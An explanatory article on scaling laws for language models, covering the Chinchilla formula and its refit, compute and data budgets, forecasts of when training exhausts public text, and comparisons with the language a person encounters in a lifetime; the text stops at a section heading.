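# Training data limits for large AI models: lifetime-scale datasets, small training exercises, and the bounds set by data and compute

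## How model size, data and compute determine what a model learns

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge and skill by predicting text. Their ability depends on the size of the model, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Three claims about these quantities recur in the debate over where AI progress is heading. The first is that a large model's training data already contain more than a person could absorb in a lifetime. The second is that small training exercises, short or artificial tasks that may look nothing like ordinary text, can build general ability. The third is that better architectures, meaning better internal designs for the network, will eventually stop helping, so that only data and compute limit what a model learns. Judging these claims requires a way to estimate how much a model gains from an extra trillion tokens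 or a doubling of compute. The usual starting point is a formula from 2022.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits it up. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model of that name was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and estimates that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

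During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most of the six openly released models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, assign probabilities to 250,624 possible tokens. If the model gave the true next token probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model's loss is its average penalty on text it was not trained on. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. A loss of 2 means roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

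Learning consists of adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the true token would have received a slightly higher probability. The training program does this for a batch of text, moves to the next batch, and repeats until the budget or the text runs out. The arithmetic is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

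C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this estimate with a full count of operations for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. For Chinchilla, the model their scaling law is named after, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give an estimate of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

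The compute estimate needs adjusting for the many current models that use a mixture-of-experts design. These models contain many blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them, so N usually stands for the active parameters only, as in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). DeepSeek trained its model on 33 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about sixteen times the figure for Chinchilla.

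### The Chinchilla law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, so each doubling of a resource cuts the loss by a fixed, small percentage. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, uses the model-size exponent of 0.076 to show that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters.

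Kaplan's group also concluded that new compute should go mostly into bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and most of the big models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule length for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so training on fewer tokens seemed less effective than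 it was.

Chinchilla tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better than Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, for the same compute. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs has three terms:

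L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, because N parameters can represent only a limited amount even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for limited data, because the model has taken a finite number of learning steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast the two penalties shrink as N and D grow.

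The constants have been questioned. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours in a published chart, then refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
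| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged its errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best answer. The Chinchilla team confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added to the error. These mistakes produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. They also produced constants that implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The refit also gives about 20.

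Neither column describes a 2026 model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) stresses that a fit of this kind holds only for one family of architectures, one mix of data and one training recipe. The constants are still useful for showing how the terms trade off, and the worked figures below use the refit for that purpose.

### Dividing a compute budget

With compute fixed, parameters and tokens compete, because C = 6ND. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size penalty by about 1% of αA/N^α. It also leaves enough compute for about 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty by about 1% of βB/D^β. So long as the gain exceeds the cost, the developer should enlarge the model; when the cost exceeds the gain, a smaller model on more text does better. The lowest loss lies where the two are equal:

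αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The formal derivation substitutes D = C/(6N) into the law, differentiates with respect to N and sets the result to zero. Solving for the best model size gives

N = G(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

and the best number of tokens is then C/(6N). If α and β are equal, a is one half. Parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, and the ratio between them stays the same at every scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes both exponents to be 1/3, which leaves the ratio to depend on the coefficients alone. In the refit a is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, so the balance between the two exponents is much better established than A or B.

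For Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, the refitted constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is usually rounded to 20 as a rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the same budget yields 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which match Chinchilla's actual model size and token count. Even when model size and data are scaled optimally, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, the part above E.

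It is less certain how far the rule extends. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and a slight bend in their curves suggested that even smaller models might be best at high compute budgets. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula and a modified version to the same grids of runs. The modified version followed the measured optimum more closely. At the compute scale of frontier models, the two versions gave optimal ratios that differed a hundredfold.

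Commercial developers deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio minimises training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. On the refitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, can reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text and about 30% more training compute. Each token it generates then costs about half as much, and for a model with millions of users that saving outweighs the extra training cost. This practice, called overtraining, is now normal. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) puts three leading open mixture-of-experts models at about 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter. Mixture-of-experts designs may themselves favour a higher ratio, but not by enough to explain these figures. Small models go further.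 The 3.7-billion-parameter model in the K2-Horizon family was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, close to 6,000 per parameter. Researchers who want to compare designs cheaply often stay near 20, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) does with 20 billion tokens for a billion active parameters. Overtraining saves money on use but requires more text, so it brings a shortage of data closer.

### Compute-limited and data-limited training

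The Chinchilla calculation assumes that text is free and unlimited. Under that assumption, training is compute-limited. Extra compute allows both a larger model and more tokens, while extra text alone doesn't help because there is no compute to process it. Training is data-limited when the developer has already used all the suitable text. Extra compute can then only go into a larger model, which reduces the penalty from limited model size but not the penalty from limited data.

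The table gives the loss in each case, calculated with the refitted formula. Both rows start from Chinchilla's compute budget, and the model is trained on each token once.

| Supply of fresh text | Loss at the start | Double the compute, same text | Double the text, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (compute-limited) | 1.974 | 1.956 | 1.974 |
| 200 billion tokens (data-limited) | 2.012 | 2.003 | 1.989 |

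In the data-limited row, the compute budget goes into a model of 490 billion parameters. Doubling the compute lowers the loss less than half as much as doubling the text, and each further doubling of compute helps less than the one before. Even an infinitely large model trained on 200 billion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.970, the sum of E and the data penalty. That is barely better than the 1.974 a 70-billion-parameter model reaches when text is plentiful. Differences of a few hundredths matter because the whole reducible loss at this scale is only about 0.16 to 0.2.

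A limited number of parameters also sets a minimum loss. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited fresh text would approach a loss of 1.899, which is E plus the penalty for the model's size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, classify training runs as compute-bound, data-bound or model-bound, depending on which resource limits them.

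All of this assumes fresh tokens. In the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, D counts tokens that the model sees once, and nearly all their experiments stopped before the end of the first epoch, the first full pass through the dataset. A second pass over the same text uses as much compute as the first, but the model learns less from it, so a formula for training on repeated data needs extra terms. Bryant and Liu identify two further faults in the formula when data are not plentiful. Its predicted loss rises without limit as the dataset shrinks towards nothing, but it should level off at the loss of a model that guesses at random. The formula also always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, although a model with far more parameters than its data can support may memorise its training text and do worse on new text.

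The simple addition of two penalties is itself an approximation. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined 404 published training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Their remedy is to raise the sum of the penalties to a power k, which the fit determines:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. This additive version is accurate in the middle of the range, but is off by up to several percent when a large model has little data or a small model has a lot. The data-limited row above, with 0.4 tokens per parameter, is close to the first case, so its third decimal place is unreliable, though its direction is sound.

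### Stages of training

The scaling laws describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a broad collection of text. This stage uses most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. In a step its developers call mid-training, they then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more emphasis on long documents, reasoning and coding.

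Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as good answers to questions or complete records of a task done well. The model learns to predict the tokens in these examples, using the same mechanics as in pretraining. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, though the amount is no longer tiny. The largest K2-Horizon model used about 330 billion tokens for fine-tuning.

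In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a problem and produces an attempt, which may include a long chain of reasoning or a series of actions in a computer environment. An automatic check scores the result, for example by running a program against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and the steps of failed ones less likely. Nobody has to supply the right text in advance, so the scarce inputs are problems and reliable checks, and the model generates the rest of its training data.

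Developers combine the stages in various orders. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, improved each with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The K2 team first ran reinforcement learning in five domains, then merged the resulting models and fine-tuned the merged model. The choice of algorithm may matter less than the supply of tasks, and the Chinchilla law has no term for either. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it kept a standard procedure for these later stages, and it credits essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments.

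### Loss as a measure of ability

Even within pretraining, loss measures ability only indirectly. It is an average over all tokens, so a digit that makes a calculation right or wrong counts no more than a comma. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, which is why careful scaling studies also test their models on tasks.

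Lower loss usually comes with better exam results, as a comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher shows. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. On the MMLU exam questions, it did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to the exam questions than to the loss comparison, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and so was more likely to have already seen some of the test passages.

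Training after pretraining further weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final result even when the steps don't resemble anything a person would have written, and a model can become much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Developers can therefore use a forecast of pretraining loss to estimate how well a model will predict text like its training data, but not how much ability they can add through later training.

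## How much text exists and how fast training uses it up

How close developers are to data-limited training depends on how much usable text exists and how quickly training runs grow. Most forecasts rely on a single estimate of the available text, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised the paper heavily in 2024. Their revised estimate is about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people.

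### From web pages to usable tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated how much text is on the indexed web, the part that search engines can find. They used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as the number of pages. They multiplied this by the average amount of plain text on a page, about 7,000 bytes, which they took from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages behind most open training sets. At about four bytes per token, the total is roughly 440 trillion tokens.

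All three numbers are uncertain. Google's index, for instance, might hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. The team repeated the multiplication many times with values drawn from each range. The median result was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or near-duplicates, so Villalobos and colleagues adjusted for quality. In one experiment they relied on, researchers cleaned a sample of Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size, then discarded half of what remained. The model trained on the final tenth performed best, and adding the discarded text back was no better than repeating the good text. The team concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance.

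The last adjustment was for repetition, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated passes can multiply a dataset's effective size by 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5, since reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes. Keeping 20% of 510 trillion raw tokens and multiplying by four for repetition gives about 400 trillion, the paper's projected stock for 2028. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in their summary of *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the present stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

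The 300 trillion figure therefore includes repeated training on the same text. Only about 75 to 100 trillion tokens of it are unique, a distinction many accounts of the estimate omit.

As a check, the team also estimated the stock from the number of people online. They calculated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in all to date. That total includes closed platforms and text of any quality, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

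The estimate has changed a great deal since 2022, when the team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024 because they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could match or beat those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five, though the web itself had hardly changed. Another finding about which text is worth training on could change the estimate just as much.

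### The forecast and the datasets of 2026

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave the results equal weight. One projection extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from a forecast of compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. In the combined projection, a single training run uses the full stock in 2028 at the median, and between 2026 and 2032 with 80% probability. Overtraining brings the date forward to 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter, and to 2025 with a hundred times as many.

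No developer has disclosed a dataset of that size. These are some of the larger ones from the past two years:

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 15.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion |
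| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

Epoch estimates that the largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, so growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced sets of about 58 trillion by 2026. The biggest disclosed sets hold about 33 trillion, a little over half that, and did not grow between 2025 and 2026. On this evidence, datasets grew more slowly than forecast. Still, 33 trillion tokens is about a third of all the unique usable text in Epoch's estimate, so a developer with a dataset that size can triple it only once before having to repeat text.

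The evidence covers only companies that publish their figures, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose training-set sizes for their leading models. Villalobos and colleagues therefore had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data. They inferred from the models' estimated compute that each had used about 13 trillion tokens. Training-set sizes for the strongest models of 2026 can also be estimated only from compute.

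### How fast compute is growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, reports growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a wider group of notable AI models. Both figures cover every stage of training. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share, so fourfold a year is a reasonable estimate for pretraining alone.

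Web text grows by perhaps 3% a year. The number of internet users and the amount of text on an average page each rise by 2 to 4% a year, while old pages disappear. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth between 0 and 10%. Human writing probably grows more slowly than the web as a whole. *A third of the new web is now machine-written* (Linford, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages. Over a third of those published since the launch of ChatGPT showed significant signs of AI authorship.

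At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the text needed for training grows with the square root of compute. Compute grows fourfold each year, so the need for text doubles each year, while the supply grows by 3%.

The largest known training run is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data gives Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts a New York Times feature of October 2026 that rounds this to nearly an octillion (10²⁷) and compares it with 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018, a fifty-million-fold rise in eight years. The previous record, according to Epoch AI, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The record less than doubled over those fourteen months, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by more than six. Larger runs may have gone unnoticed, since Our World in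 Data finds no compute figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

Chip supply is one reason to expect slower growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the rate for training compute. Developers can outpace chip sales for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they have some room to do this. They can also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, accounting for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers could start later with better chips and methods. On current trends, leading runs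 will reach that length around 2027.

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt and take about two years to build. Many data centre companies no longer wait for a grid connection. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that would supply data centres directly. If companies build even a tenth of it, power will not limit a single training run for some years.

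Sources disagree about whether money is the main constraint on AI compute. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending supports that view for now. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, on a path of fourfold growth a year. The longer trend in training costs, a 3.5-fold rise each year, is harder to sustain because training can grow faster than total investment only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the large cloud companies will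 rise by about a third, from $770 billion in 2026 to just over $1 trillion in 2027.

Existing hardware could nevertheless support a much larger run than any so far. Epoch measures data centres in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run might achieve a third of that. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, so nine months of training on the whole site would use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over twelve times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Hyperion site is expected to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which could provide about 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. Companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so actual runs will probably be smaller.

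### When a training run would need all the text

The date can be worked out from the formula for training compute. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and C = 6ND becomes

C = 6D²/r

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens call for a model with 15 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter the model has 3 trillion parameters, and training it takes 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, the number of years until a run needs compute C is

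t = ln(C/C₀) / ln g

If we start from 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026 and assume fourfold growth, the answers are 2.4 years and 1.2 years. The table gives the results for both ends of Epoch's 90% interval.

| Stock, including rereading | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, mid-2027 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, already passed |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, early 2029 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, late 2027 |
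| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, late 2030 | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, autumn 2029 |

Because the compute needed rises with the square of the data, even a very large error in the estimated stock of text changes the date when training uses it up by only a few years. Ten times as much text supports a hundred times as much compute, an increase that takes 3.3 years when compute grows fourfold a year. Villalobos similarly told Nature in 2024 that a tenfold increase in text would add around three years. If the web grows by 3% a year, the 2029 date is delayed by little more than a month.

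The growth rate of compute matters more. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two dates in the middle row move to autumn 2028 and autumn 2027. If it can grow only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, they move to spring 2030 and summer 2028. The starting point is probably also too high, because the estimate for GPT-6 Astra covers all its training, not just pretraining. If pretraining used half of that compute, every future date in the table moves six months later.

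Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, by contrast, use more text for the same compute budget, because they need less compute per token. The figures in *DeepSeek-V4* imply about 670 tokens per active parameter for the larger model. At this ratio, training on 300 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had spent all the compute in that estimate on pretraining at this ratio, it would have needed about 320 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 56 trillion.

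Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company falls in that range. It is unlikely to be near the top, because overtraining takes the most compute for the largest models and developers tend to do less of it with them. OpenAI may also have spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, or trained partly on synthetic data. Still, the calculation shows that a company with this much compute could already be short of text, even though the published datasets are far smaller than the stock.

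Repeating text would not delay these dates further, because the 300 trillion figure already assumes that developers train on good text several times. The 100-trillion row applies to a developer who wants to use each text only once.

Pretraining would continue to improve for a time after the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models on a fixed dataset could bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, after which improvement levels off.

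### Text and other data outside the estimate

Epoch's estimate covers public text whether or not its owners allow training on it, and many now refuse. Nature reported that in the most heavily used, highest-quality sources of three large web datasets, the share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. A developer that respects these restrictions has less text available than Epoch estimates.

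Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and calculated that adding all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. No company is likely to get that much. The text belongs to competing firms, most of it is of lower quality than the filtered web, and training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy.

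Scanned books are easier to obtain. TMTPost's July 2026 article *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* describes how AI companies buy used books through a data broker called ISBNdb in orders of up to a million, cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in this way. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that its scanning of lawfully bought books was fair use. One reason companies want used books is that those printed before 2022 contain no chatbot text.

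Books can add quality but not much volume. At about 100,000 tokens a book, two million books hold 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4's training set. ISBNdb lists about 111 million titles. If every one were a different book of that length, they would hold about 11 trillion tokens, enough to cover only months of growth in demand if demand doubles each year.

The number of tokens that video can supply depends almost entirely on how finely a model divides the picture. Villalobos and colleagues counted 30 tokens for each second of video and estimated that the web holds 1,350 trillion tokens of video, plus 300 trillion of images. They judged this too little to prevent a shortage. Parekh reports that Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which simulate physical scenes, on 20 million hours of video, or 9 quadrillion tokens. That is about 125,000 tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second, the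 same footage would make only about 2 trillion. Token counts therefore cannot show how much video could add to a language model. Finding out would take experiments on how far training on video improves performance on text, and Villalobos and colleagues say this kind of transfer needs more research.

### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of available text varies widely between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If usable text followed the same proportions, Epoch's global total of 300 trillion tokens would include about 4 trillion in Chinese, and only about a quarter to a third of that would be distinct text. The true amount could be well above this, because W3Techs counts websites, not words.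 TMTPost similarly concludes that the 14.8 trillion high-quality tokens DeepSeek-V3 required do not exist in Chinese.

One cause is that so much Chinese writing is inside apps. WeChat, the dominant messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share their data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, train their own models, so this hurts independent developers such as DeepSeek most. Publishers have also started to add bans on AI training to their terms.

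Beijing has responded by treating data as infrastructure. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a nationwide plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, autonomous driving and robotics. These datasets could help specialised industrial models a lot, but they would add less to the general supply of Chinese prose, which is what pretraining lacks.

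So far the shortage has not kept Chinese developers from building strong models, because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another. DeepSeek trains on text in many languages, and before any fine-tuning the larger DeepSeek-V4 model scored 90.8% on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 90.1% on MMLU, its English counterpart. Mathematics and chemistry are the same in both languages, but local history, regional law and everyday custom are often written down only in the local language, so a model can't learn them from English text. DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual collection to capture this less common knowledge from different cultures. Speakers of languages with far less text than Chinese, and with no state programme to collect more, face a larger gap.

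## How training data compare with a human lifetime, and why people need less

All the Chinese text on the public web may be too little to pretrain a leading model, yet Chinese children become fluent on a tiny fraction of that amount. How much less data people need than models depends on what counts as data. Researchers suggest that people need less because evolution prepared the brain, earlier experience makes new tasks easy, people practise in their imagination, and the brain is far bigger than any model. There is evidence for each of these explanations, but together they do not yet fully account for the difference.

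### Words in a lifetime

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18 and 935 million by age 80. At three-quarters of a word per token, the totals are about 280 million and 1.25 billion tokens.

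This rate is generous for speech alone. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, takes a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the language produced around a child, which is just over 2,000 words per waking hour. Some children hear only a tenth as much and reach about 30 million words by the age of 20. Someone who reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that American children have encountered fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a range of 100 million to a billion by the age of 13.

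The table compares these totals with the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Person | Words | Tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears little language, age 20 | 30 million | 40 million | 825,000 |
| 2,000 words an hour, age 18 | 210 million | 280 million | 118,000 |
| Heavy reader, age 20 | 400 million | 530 million | 62,000 |
| 2,000 words an hour, age 80 | 935 million | 1.25 billion | 26,000 |

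Patel assumes that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference between models and people "close to a million fold", which matches the upper end of that range. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 36,000 times as large as an 18-year-old's 280 million, and one of 300 trillion is about a million times as large.

BERT was the first of the transformer models from which today's systems descend to be trained on more than a human lifetime's worth of words. Google released it in October 2018, after training it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, or three and a half lifetimes. OpenAI's first GPT model, released a few months earlier, had used about 800 million words, just short of one lifetime. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with about 40 gigabytes of web text, according to *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026). At four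 bytes per token, that is about 10 billion tokens, or eight lifetimes.

These ratios compare learners that end up knowing different things. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), point out that large models now predict the next word much better than people do. One reason is that the models remember far more phrases and facts, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace. They can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times, fewer than a person would need. Much of a large training set therefore supplies knowledge that no individual has. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on as many words as a child gets and see what it can do.

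### What models learn from a child's share of words

Researchers have run this comparison every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard collection contains speech to children, everyday dialogue, children's books, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. Since 2025, the rules have also limited repetition, so a model in the larger category can process at most a billion words in total.

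In the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, the best entries came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences are grammatical, Wilcox and colleagues report. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the third round matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The test was BLiMP, in which a model must give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the faulty one. Models evidently do not need trillions of tokens to learn most English grammar.

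Meaning is much harder for these models to learn than grammar. All the entries fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday world knowledge, where guessing scores 50%, they scored below 60%. *Baby Scale* (2026) also found that, in models trained on the speech that individual children heard, more input improved grammar but had much less effect on meaning and world knowledge.

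Child-sized datasets also don't teach a model to pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test their entries by prompting, but had to fine-tune them on each task instead. They cite earlier work which found that the attention circuits behind in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard far less can learn the rules of a new board game at school, as Frank notes. The human advantage is therefore smaller in learning grammar than in learning what words mean and using them to learn other things.

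Competitors have most often tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, with little success. New training objectives and architectures have worked better, but progress has not been steady. In 2025, the previous year's winner, which the organisers used as a baseline, had a higher average score than any new entry in the 100-million-word category. The early rounds used only English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a category for English, Dutch and Chinese, which will show how far the results hold in other languages.

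### Counting what the senses take in

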